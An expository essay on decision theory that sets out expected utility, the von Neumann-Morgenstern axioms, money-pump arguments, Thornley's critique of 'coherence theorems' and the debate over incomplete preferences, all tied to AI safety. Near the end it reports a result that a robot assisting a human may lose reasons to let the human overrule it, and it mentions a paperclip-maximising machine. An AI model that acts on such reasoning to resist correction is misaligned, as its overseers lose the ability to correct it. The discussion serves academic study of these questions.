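# Whether rational agents need a utility function, and why a single purpose is hard to justify

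## What does it mean to have a utility function?

In decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. According to expected utility theory, the standard view, an agent who is unsure how things will turn out should prefer the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

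The idea of a utility function began with gambling. Blaise Pascal, in letters to Pierre Fermat in 1654, valued a gamble at the amount of money it would pay on average. Nicolas Bernoulli later devised a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, for a prize that starts at $2 and doubles with every tail. The expected payoff, $2 × ½ + $4 × ¼ + $8 × ⅛ and so on, is infinite, yet most people would pay only a small amount to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each proposed that gamblers should instead average the satisfaction, or utility, that money brings, since a further dollar matters less to someone who already has many. But it is unclear whether people can find their exact utilities by introspection, as the philosopher Lara Buchak notes in *Decision Theory*. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities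 from an agent's preferences between pairs of options, which are easier to observe.

### Preferences and goals

A preference compares two options, and A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A. The agent strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B, when A ≼ B holds but B ≼ A does not, and is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both hold. These definitions also allow neither to hold, as when the agent has no view on how A and B compare.

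People disagree about what a preference is. Many economists hold a "revealed preference" view, on which preferring an option means choosing it or being disposed to choose it. Every pair of options then gets a ranking automatically, since an agent faced with two options ends up with one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that one option is more desirable, and that this judgement explains the choice. On that view, a person can take one of two jobs without having judged it better.

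Preferences cover both final goals (many writers say "terminal"), which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help to achieve other goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a shopper who pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper puts the keys back and orders a chocolate pizza.

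In his second example, a man's sister has pneumonia. She will live with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not. He assigns utility 1 to the outcome in which she lives and 0 to the one in which she dies, so the action of giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it has 0.3. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental goal, so it depends on his beliefs. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her, but his utility function would stay the same.

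A final goal need not override everything else. If saving the sister would somehow lead to a black hole swallowing the Earth, the brother would, with great sorrow, let her die. Her life would still be one of his final goals, but he assigns utility to the whole course of events, and the loss of the Earth outweighs her recovery. A single utility function can therefore include several final goals, each of which raises or lowers the utility of the whole outcome.

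### From a ranking to a scale

If an agent can compare every pair of outcomes in a finite list, and its preferences never go in a circle, then we can number the outcomes so that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B. These numbers are called ordinal utilities, and only their order has meaning. Numbering three outcomes 1, 2 and 3 represents the same ranking as numbering them 1, 2 and 1,000. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Topaz is rated 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, but the numbers don't show how much harder topaz is.

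An agent's ranking of outcomes does not alone settle what to do under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with nothing to carry is best, staying dry with an umbrella is second, and getting wet is worst. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. If expected utilities are to guide choices, the gaps between the numbers must reflect something about the agent.

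### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern found that something in preferences between gambles. They considered lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Write {pA, (1−p)B} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize, and the prizes can themselves be lotteries, in which case the agent looks only at the overall chances of the final outcomes. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms, which apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

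- Completeness: A ≼ B or B ≼ A. For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. An agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.
- Independence: for any probability p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
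- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p for which B ∼ {pC, (1−p)A}. Some gamble between the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M),

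where EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ), the O's being the possible outcomes of L and the p's their probabilities. Decision theorists call this a representation theorem. It is a result about the pattern of the agent's preferences, and an agent can fit the pattern without ever calculating an expected utility.

Continuity implies that a small enough chance of dying is worth taking for $10. Many people would reject this at first, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

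Critics have resisted independence more stubbornly. The French economist Maurice Allais introduced this kind of example in the early 1950s. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the four lotteries pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

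Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ because they would rather not risk a certain $2,400, but prefer L₃ to L₄ because they may well win nothing whichever they pick. The two choices differ only in the last column, and within each choice both lotteries pay the same in that column. Under Independence, the column should therefore make no difference. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires the reverse. Some theorists reply that the outcomes are incompletely described, since winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than just winning nothing. Others, including Buchak, weaken Independence to let agents give separate weight to risk. Much of the case that rationality requires the axioms depends on the claim that agents who violate them expose themselves to sure losses.

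### Measuring utility

The theorem also gives a way to measure utility. We can set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The utility of any outcome in between is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists.

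Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives her a ¾ chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of ¾ on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If a very small chance of Cardiff were enough to make her indifferent, Bangkok's utility would be only slightly above Amsterdam's.

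We still need to show why she should rank every other lottery by its expected utility. Suppose she faces an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. By Independence, she can swap Bangkok for the gamble she finds equally good, which gives a ¾ chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Her overall chance of Cardiff is then ½ × ¾ = ⅜, and she otherwise gets Amsterdam. The same kind of swap turns any lottery into a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility. She prefers a greater chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, so she ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

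The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be at 4, three quarters of the way up, and the new numbers would represent the traveller just as well. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Cardiff has 1⅓ times Bangkok's utility on the first scale and 1¼ times on the second, so that ratio depends on the scale. But the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales. Johanna Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that these ratios of differences are what all the functions that represent an agent have in common. Similarly, twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, but a rise of twenty degrees Celsius is still twice a rise of ten when both are measured in Fahrenheit.

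For the same reason, we cannot use the numbers to compare one person with another. Two travellers may both place Bangkok ¾ of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, even if one of them has always longed to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Their preferences don't show which of them would gain more from the trip.

The ratios do capture an agent's willingness to take risks. If someone prefers a certain $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150, their utility function rises more from $50 to $100 than from $100 to $150. The last $50 might add less to their life, or they might dislike risk itself, but the preference and the utility function are the same in either case.

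### Two readings of utility

Theorists disagree about what a utility function is. On one reading, which Thoma calls constructivist, it is a convenient summary of an agent's preferences and does not exist apart from them. On this view, an agent whose preferences break the axioms has no utility function, and telling an agent to maximise expected utility amounts to telling it to have preferences that satisfy the axioms.

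On the realist reading, utility is a psychological quantity that guides choice and could in principle be measured. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took it to be pleasure. As a theory of rational choice, this has the awkward implication that it is never rational to accept less pleasure oneself to make someone else happier. Modern realists usually take utility to be strength of desire, which avoids the problem because a person can strongly desire someone else's happiness. On the realist reading, an agent can have utilities and fail to act on them, as people do when they want one thing more but choose another.

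Buchak separates two questions that this division combines: whether preferences define utility or merely reveal it, and whether utility is psychologically real or a formal device. Functionalists, who identify a mental state at least partly by the role it plays, hold that utility is psychologically real and partly defined by its role in preference.

The theorem by itself supports only the first reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility stresses that being representable by a utility function is different from having one. If a theorist can describe an agent as maximising expected utility, with beliefs that obey the laws of probability, the theorist can also describe the same agent as doing something else, with beliefs that break those laws. A further argument is needed to show that the first description is the true one. Buchak adds, as a difficulty for realists,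 that an agent may maximise the expectation of a function that does not measure its actual desires. So the claim that rational agents have utility functions is fairly modest if it concerns the pattern of their preferences, but much more ambitious if it concerns what goes on inside them.

Other representation theorems derive an agent's beliefs as well as its utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but in 1954 Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts, which he treated as assignments of outcomes to states of the world. Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker assigned both probabilities and utilities to propositions, so the agent does not have to rank acts that nobody could perform. However, their axioms do not determine a unique set of probabilities.

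### One scale and one purpose

All these axioms concern how preferences fit together, whatever those preferences are about. Buchak compares them with the laws of logic. We can tell that preferences break Transitivity without asking whether the things preferred are worth having, just as we can tell that beliefs are inconsistent without knowing whether any of them is true. This attitude goes back to David Hume, who thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. People who think some ends are irrational in themselves can still accept expected utility theory but, as Thoma says, they must regard it as incomplete.

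A utility function is single-purpose if it depends on only one kind of thing. For example, a machine's utility for any outcome might be the number of paperclips in it. This machine would be indifferent between a flourishing city and a desert if both contained the same number of paperclips. It would prefer an even chance of thirty paperclips or none to a certain ten, because the gamble yields fifteen paperclips on average. Its preferences would satisfy all four axioms.

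A woman might care about her friends, her health, her work and the fairness of her society. She might give up some income for time with her friends, though less readily as her income shrinks, and risk her health for a good enough cause if the risk is small. If she ranks all the combinations of these things, and the gambles between them, in a way that satisfies the axioms, she also has a utility function, which depends on many different things.

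An agent that maximises one number can still want many things. The traveller's utility of 1 for Cardiff may sum up the sea air, a cheap hotel and an aunt she has not seen for years. She wants all three, and the number represents where the trip stands among her options. Utility in this sense is not a further good that she is trying to obtain. The axioms, if rationality does require them, establish only that an agent's preferences fit one scale, not that the agent pursues one thing.

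A person with many concerns may still find the axioms hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether there is any good answer to whose life contains more good, an ascetic monk's or a happy libertine's. Yet Completeness requires anyone who assigns utilities to both lives to compare them. The paperclip machine doesn't have this difficulty, because any two numbers of paperclips can be compared.

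## Does avoiding sure losses require a utility function?

The most popular argument for the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms is that an agent who breaks them will, in some situations, give up things it values and get nothing in return. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought this argument into discussions of AI in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). He argued that self-improving AI systems will converge on the kind of decision-making that von Neumann described. One of his examples is a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time taking taxis in a circle between the three cities.

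Yudkowsky extended the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two or three. Yudkowsky calls her plan a dominated strategy, because keeping her fruit would have left her better off in one respect she cares about and worse off in none. She would have avoided it if she had valued oranges at a consistent number of apples.

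The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people by moving the money. To save as many as possible, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he would never name one.

These examples make the idea attractive, but they don't show that every axiom can be defended with such an argument. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to supply one for each. A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent's own preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson requires that the agent know all the trades in advance, because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do.

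### A circle of preferences

Gustafsson begins with an academic in 1955 who has three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time she gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

She holds contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C, and she agrees. He offers to swap C for B, and she agrees again. Then he offers to give her back A in exchange for B and a $20 bribe. Call this outcome A−, the full professorship less $20. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays. She now has the contract she started with and $20 less, and the dean can start again. (Gustafsson's dean takes a bribe for every swap, but one is enough.)

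This pump works only if she considers each offer without looking ahead. If she knows about all three, she can start from the last one and reason backwards (backward induction). She knows that if she held B, she would pay for A−. Swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A−, while refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C to A, so presumably she also prefers C to A−, and she would refuse. At the start, then, she is choosing between ending up with C or A. She takes C, turns down the next offer and keeps her $20, even though her preferences still go in a circle.

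In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that works even on an agent who foresees it. The exploiter repeats offers that the agent has turned down. The argument assumes that the agent trusts herself to choose rationally in the future, even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. But someone who has just made an irrational choice might reasonably doubt that her next one will be better. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz described a pump that doesn't need this assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020).

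### The Upfront Money Pump

In their version, the dean asks for the bribe first. The academic holds contract A and knows that he will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays $20 and keeps her contract, which gives her A−.
2. She swaps A for B.
3. She swaps A for C.

If she refuses all three, she keeps A for free.

The last offer is C, which she would accept because she prefers it to A. Refusing the dean's earlier offer of B would therefore leave her with C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept B. Refusing to pay the bribe would then leave her with B, and since she prefers A− to B, she pays. She ends up with A−, though she could have had A by saying no three times.

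Foresight is the reason she pays, because she can see that she would not refuse all three offers. If she considered each offer on its own, she would refuse the bribe (A is better than A−), refuse B (A is better than B), accept C, and lose nothing.

She also doesn't have to trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Suppose she could reach the offer of C without having chosen irrationally. Then, when the dean offered B, she could count on taking C later, so refusing B would have been irrational. This contradicts the supposition, so she can reach the offer of C only by irrationally refusing B. Now suppose she could reach the offer of B without having chosen irrationally. She would accept B, because refusing it is irrational. But she prefers A− to B, so refusing the bribe was irrational, which again contradicts the supposition. She must therefore pay at the start. With more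 rounds of offers, Gustafsson can make her pay over $1,000,000.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggests that the academic could avoid the money pump by refusing any option that might lead to an outcome she would reject if she could choose directly among all the outcomes. Given a direct choice among A, A−, B and C, she would reject A−, since A is better than A− and better than everything A− is better than. So she refuses the bribe and ends up with B. Gustafsson replies that she is still choosing B even though she prefers A−, which is irrational by the proof above. He also constructs a longer pump, with gambles, in which she would reject every outcome she can now get, so she cannot use Ahmed's rule to decide which to avoid.

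Transitivity also forbids some patterns that mix strict preference with indifference. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and money. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent within each of those pairs. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three. Gustafsson turns these preferences into a circle by adding small costs. The drinker prefers one lump for free to two lumps for 1 cent, and two lumps for 1 cent to three lumps for 2 cents, because the cups in each pair taste the same to her and the first costs less. If the sweeter taste is worth more than 2 cents to her, she also prefers three lumps for 2 cents to one lump for free. The Upfront Money Pump then works against her too. If saving a cent would not make her prefer the cheaper cup, her indifference is like the preferential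 gaps that Completeness forbids, and Gustafsson has another pump for those.

### Allais's choices and Independence

Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's choices with round numbers:

| Gamble | Prize |
|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million for certain |
| 1B | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| 2A | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
| 2B | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

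Most people prefer 1A to 1B, but 2B to 2A. Gamble 2A is the same as tossing a coin and playing 1A if it lands tails, and 2B is the same as tossing a coin and playing 1B if it lands tails, because half of 90% is 45%. According to Independence, adding the coin should make no difference, so anyone who prefers 1A to 1B should also prefer 2A to 2B.

Yudkowsky describes a game in which someone with these preferences loses money. A switch is set to A, and in a minute he will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, she plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss she is choosing between 2A and 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now she is choosing between 1A and 1B, so she pays a second penny to move the switch back to A, where it started.

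Foresight stops this pump too, since the player won't pay to move the switch if she knows she will move it back. Gustafsson again avoids this problem by having the exploiter charge at the start. Suppose the player already has 2B, so she will play 1B if the coin lands tails. An exploiter offers to leave her alone for a penny. If she refuses and the coin lands tails, he will offer her 1A in exchange for 1B, and she knows she would accept. Refusing to pay would therefore turn her gamble into 2A. She prefers 2B, even with a penny less, so she pays. She could have kept 2B for free by refusing both offers.

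Buchak thinks that preferences like these can be rational. Her theory gives separate weight to how far the agent will give up security for a chance of something better. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r(p) is the weight the agent gives to that chance. If r(p) is always equal to p, the formula gives the expected utility. A cautious agent gives most chances less weight than that. For example, it might give a weight of 0.8 to a 90% chance, 0.3 to a 50% chance and 0.26 to a 45% chance. If the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.2, then 1A is worth 1 and 1B is worth 0.96, while 2A is worth 0.3 and 2B is worth 0.312. These are the preferences most people have. The agent has a utility function, and it ranks gambles in a consistent way, but it does not maximise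 expected utility.

This agent would still pay the penny. Buchak and other philosophers object that paying is no mistake if the agent had no way to secure the better result. At the start, she can't make her later self refuse 1A, so keeping 2B for free isn't an option. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given her preferences. But he objects to the preferences themselves, since they are the only reason she can't rely on her later self.

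His reply is more convincing against the academic than against Buchak's agent. It is hard to say what the academic would lose by giving up one of her three preferences, but Buchak's agent would have to give up its caution, and Buchak has offered a reason for being cautious that has nothing to do with money pumps. It isn't obvious that the possible loss of a penny outweighs that reason.

### Why Continuity is different

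Gustafsson does not have a true money pump for Continuity. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. She violates Continuity because no gamble between two bars and death is exactly as good to her as one bar for certain.

If she prefers two bars to one, she should still prefer two bars if they cost her a penny. She also prefers one bar to two bars with any risk of death. So she will pay a penny to remove the risk, whether it is one in ten or one in a trillion. An exploiter can make the risk so small that she will almost certainly get nothing for her penny.

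But she gets rid of the risk in exchange, so her loss is not a sure one, and paying a penny to avoid a tiny risk of death doesn't seem foolish. Gustafsson still thinks it is irrational to pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, though he admits that this may be less plausible than his principle that one shouldn't pay for what one could keep for free. He adds that someone who thinks one outcome infinitely better than another should pay any finite price for such a change, which he regards as fanatical. Someone willing to be fanatical in this way can avoid every sure loss and still violate Continuity.

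### Sticking to a plan

The money-pump arguments for the other axioms depend on a premise Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this premise, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on what it could have done earlier or what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended an alternative called resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to an earlier plan even when its present preferences alone would favour leaving it. Before the dean's first offer, the academic could decide to refuse every offer. When he offers her C, she would like to accept, but she sticks to her plan and keeps contract A and her $20. The plan seems to serve her well, since without it she would have ended up with A−.

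Gustafsson replies that this justification no longer applies when the dean offers her C, because A− is not an option by then. She can have A or C, and she prefers C. If her preferences include everything she cares about, refusing C means acting against her own judgement of what is best overall.

If making the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer prefers C to A, then she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences. That supports the argument, since its conclusion is that she should give them up. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." She might instead be able to bind herself so that she can't accept C later, but the original problem doesn't include that option. If we add it, we can also make it too expensive for her to want.

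She might also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, so that "C after breaking my plan" is a worse outcome for her than plain C. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational. Her reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and caring about it now would be like caring about money she has spent and can't recover. He acknowledges that he is now restricting what people may rationally care about, which a purely formal theory of rationality would not do. This concession is significant because the axioms were supposed to apply whatever an agent's preferences are about. If defending them requires that nobody care about keeping to their plans for its own sake, the defence won't persuade people who agree with Hume that reason cannot criticise ultimate ends.

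Separability is also more controversial in the argument for Independence than in the argument against circular preferences. Someone who prefers 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A thinks that what would have happened on heads can affect which gamble is better on tails. Separability requires her to ignore the heads branch once the coin has landed tails. If she rejects Independence, she may well reject Separability for the same reason. The academic has no such reason, because her choices do not involve chance.

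Another objection is that money pumps prove too much. Suppose someone offers a woman an endless series of trades. Each gives her a little more money, but if she accepts them all, she must return the money and pay a fee. Each trade seems worth accepting, and nobody thinks it irrational to prefer more money to less, but she ends up with a loss. Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require her to accept every trade, because if it did, she would foresee the loss and refuse the first one. But whenever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later, so every plan open to her is dominated by another. Gustafsson therefore counts it as a sign of irrationality to pay for what one could have kept, but not to miss out on a sure gain.

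### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI safety often refer to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) checked the theorems these writers cite and found that none of them proves this.

| Result | What it establishes |
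|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions have the same structure as probabilities. |
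| Complete class theorem | For an agent with complete and transitive preferences, avoiding dominated policies means maximising expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. |

The three representation theorems are not about losses. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to what the writers need, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity, so it can't show that an agent who violates either will lose anything.

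Some readers complained that Thornley was attacking a claim that few people had made. One commenter said the post was like accusing everyone who discusses impossibility theorems about voting of an error because "those things are not real theorems". Others had used "coherence theorems" to mean any theorems that bear on whether an agent is coherent. Yudkowsky says in a footnote to his essay that nothing in it is really a coherence theorem, and he describes its examples as intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist. Thornley answered that his definition came from earlier writers, and that theorems in the looser sense do not support the conclusion that capable agents must maximise expected utility.

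The complaint is partly fair as a point about terminology, but Thornley is right about the argument. A theorem follows from its axioms, and we need a separate reason to think an agent will satisfy them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, still calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result "the classical coherence theorem", but separately gives such a reason: agents with intransitive preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started, so competition may favour agents who behave as if they had a utility function.

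Gustafsson's money pumps are also reasons of this kind, and people can reject their premises. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on Completeness. This is true of his arguments for Transitivity and for the version of Independence that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem needs. But the pumps against the academic's circle and against Allais's choices work without Completeness, so an agent that leaves some options unranked could still have reason to avoid that circle and those choices.

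### Will capable agents avoid exploitation?

Gustafsson's conclusion is about rationality, and he does not claim that anyone is likely to meet his exploiters. He assumes that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force a sure loss, because whether people are rational should not depend on which trades they happen to be offered. That may be a fair assumption about rationality, but it does not help much in predicting what AI systems will be like, because a preference that would lose money only in a situation that never arises may last forever.

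In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) rejects both main premises of an argument that AI systems with human-level abilities will behave as if they maximised expected utility. The premises are that an agent who violates any of the axioms is open to exploitation, and that these AI systems will not be.

An agent can violate Continuity without being open to exploitation, because it gets a small change in the odds for its money. Bales imagines an AI designed to promote wellbeing that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of this, however small. A swindler might promise it an infinite benefit in return for £100. But the AI could ask whether the swindler was lying and whether there was a better way to use £100 to pursue the same benefit, and it would probably keep the money. Bales notes that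 we could drop Continuity and still model the AI formally, but we could predict less about what it will do.

The case for expecting AI systems to avoid exploitation is that developers will work hard to make them competent and will abandon those that are not. Bales replies that competition has not had this effect on companies. Many boards decide by majority vote. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, the board will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Companies under heavy commercial pressure still vote this way, so either these circular preferences rarely do them much harm or voting has advantages that make up for it. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. More intelligent agents make finer distinctions, which gives them more opportunities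 to be inconsistent.

The benefits of satisfying the axioms are also smaller than they seem. To run a money pump, an exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods the agent would trade for. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose its money to a fraudster with a false story or an investor who understands the market better. Developers who want to protect an AI from losses might do better to teach it about finance than to make it satisfy the axioms.

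Satisfying the axioms has disadvantages as well. An agent that distinguishes between many possible states of the world can't compute the expected utility of every option in a reasonable time, so it has to use approximations. An AI with circular preferences may also have reason to keep them in the systems it builds. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to get A rather than C, even though the AI that built it prefers C.

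Bales concludes that the benefits of being completely immune to exploitation probably do not outweigh the drawbacks. He still expects that developers and competitors will tend to push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that the systems meet often and where someone is likely to exploit them. An AI that trades with people all day would probably lose a preference that let them take its money. But an AI could go on choosing 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A indefinitely if nobody could ever profit from those choices.

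## May a rational agent leave some options unranked?

An agent that leaves two options unranked violates Completeness, and no single utility function can represent its preferences. Much of the case for the other axioms depends on Completeness too. Not minding which of two options one gets can mean two things, and only one of them satisfies the axiom. Completeness can look too trivial to question when this distinction is overlooked, because it seems that anyone offered two options must either prefer one or not mind which they get.

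### Indifference and preferential gaps

Suppose a woman can have either of two pots, each containing ten dollars, and has no preference between them. If we add a dollar to one pot, she will prefer that pot, and if we instead take a dollar out of it, she will prefer the other. Because she was indifferent, any small change to the amount in either pot settles her choice.

Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and the woman's long-lost wedding album. She has no preference here either, but if we add a dollar to the egg, she may still have none. In that case, she wasn't indifferent between the egg and the album but had a preferential gap between them. If she had considered them equally good, she would prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, because she prefers it to the egg alone. Adding a million dollars to the egg might still lead her to choose it over the album.

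Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such gaps can be rational. In their example, a flood threatens a man's mother, an avalanche threatens his father, and he has time to save only one. He has no preference. Then he remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to the relatives of flood victims, but not of avalanche victims. He would want the counselling if his mother died, but it doesn't help him decide whom to save. Trivial choices can have the same structure. Someone torn between bowling and a picnic may still be torn after the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents.

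People who can't rank two options still have to choose, and they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that this causes problems for machines that learn what people want from their choices. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people must pick one even if they find the two incomparable. Using a mathematical model of a robot that assists a human, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a human who can't rank the options will seem less than fully rational to the robot, which can weaken its reasons to let the human overrule it. They conclude that a machine learning from people's choices must allow for incomplete preferences.

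Philosophers disagree about what a gap is. Joseph Raz called the insensitivity to small improvements the "mark of incommensurability", as Francis and Gustafsson note in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). If two options are incomparable, neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang thinks there is a fourth way for options to compare besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". She calls it parity, and it is something like rough equality. The axiom fails in either case, because someone who thinks the egg and the album are on a par neither prefers one nor is indifferent.

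The mathematician Robert Aumann called Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Duarte 2026, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*). He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but he found Completeness hard to accept even as a standard people ought to meet.

One reason to doubt Completeness is that it seems too demanding for finite minds. Bales and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and that nobody could keep a consistent set of preferences over all of them. Gustafsson replies that a preference is only a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can work out any of them on request. This reply covers options that the woman has never thought about, but not the egg and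 the album, which she has compared without arriving at a ranking.

### Several utility functions at once

One utility function can't represent this woman, but two can. Suppose they give the following scores.

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 5 | 1 |
| Egg and $1 | 5.1 | 1 |
| Album | 1 | 5 |

She finds X at least as good as Y only when both functions score X at least as high as Y. She strictly prefers X if at least one of them also scores it higher. She therefore prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, since it scores higher on u₁ and the same on u₂. But the album scores lower than the egg on u₁ and higher on u₂, so she has no preference between those two. Adding the dollar raises the egg's u₁ score from 5 to 5.1, but the album still scores higher on u₂, so she still has no preference. She would prefer the egg only if we added something that raised its u₂ score to at least 5, the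 album's score.

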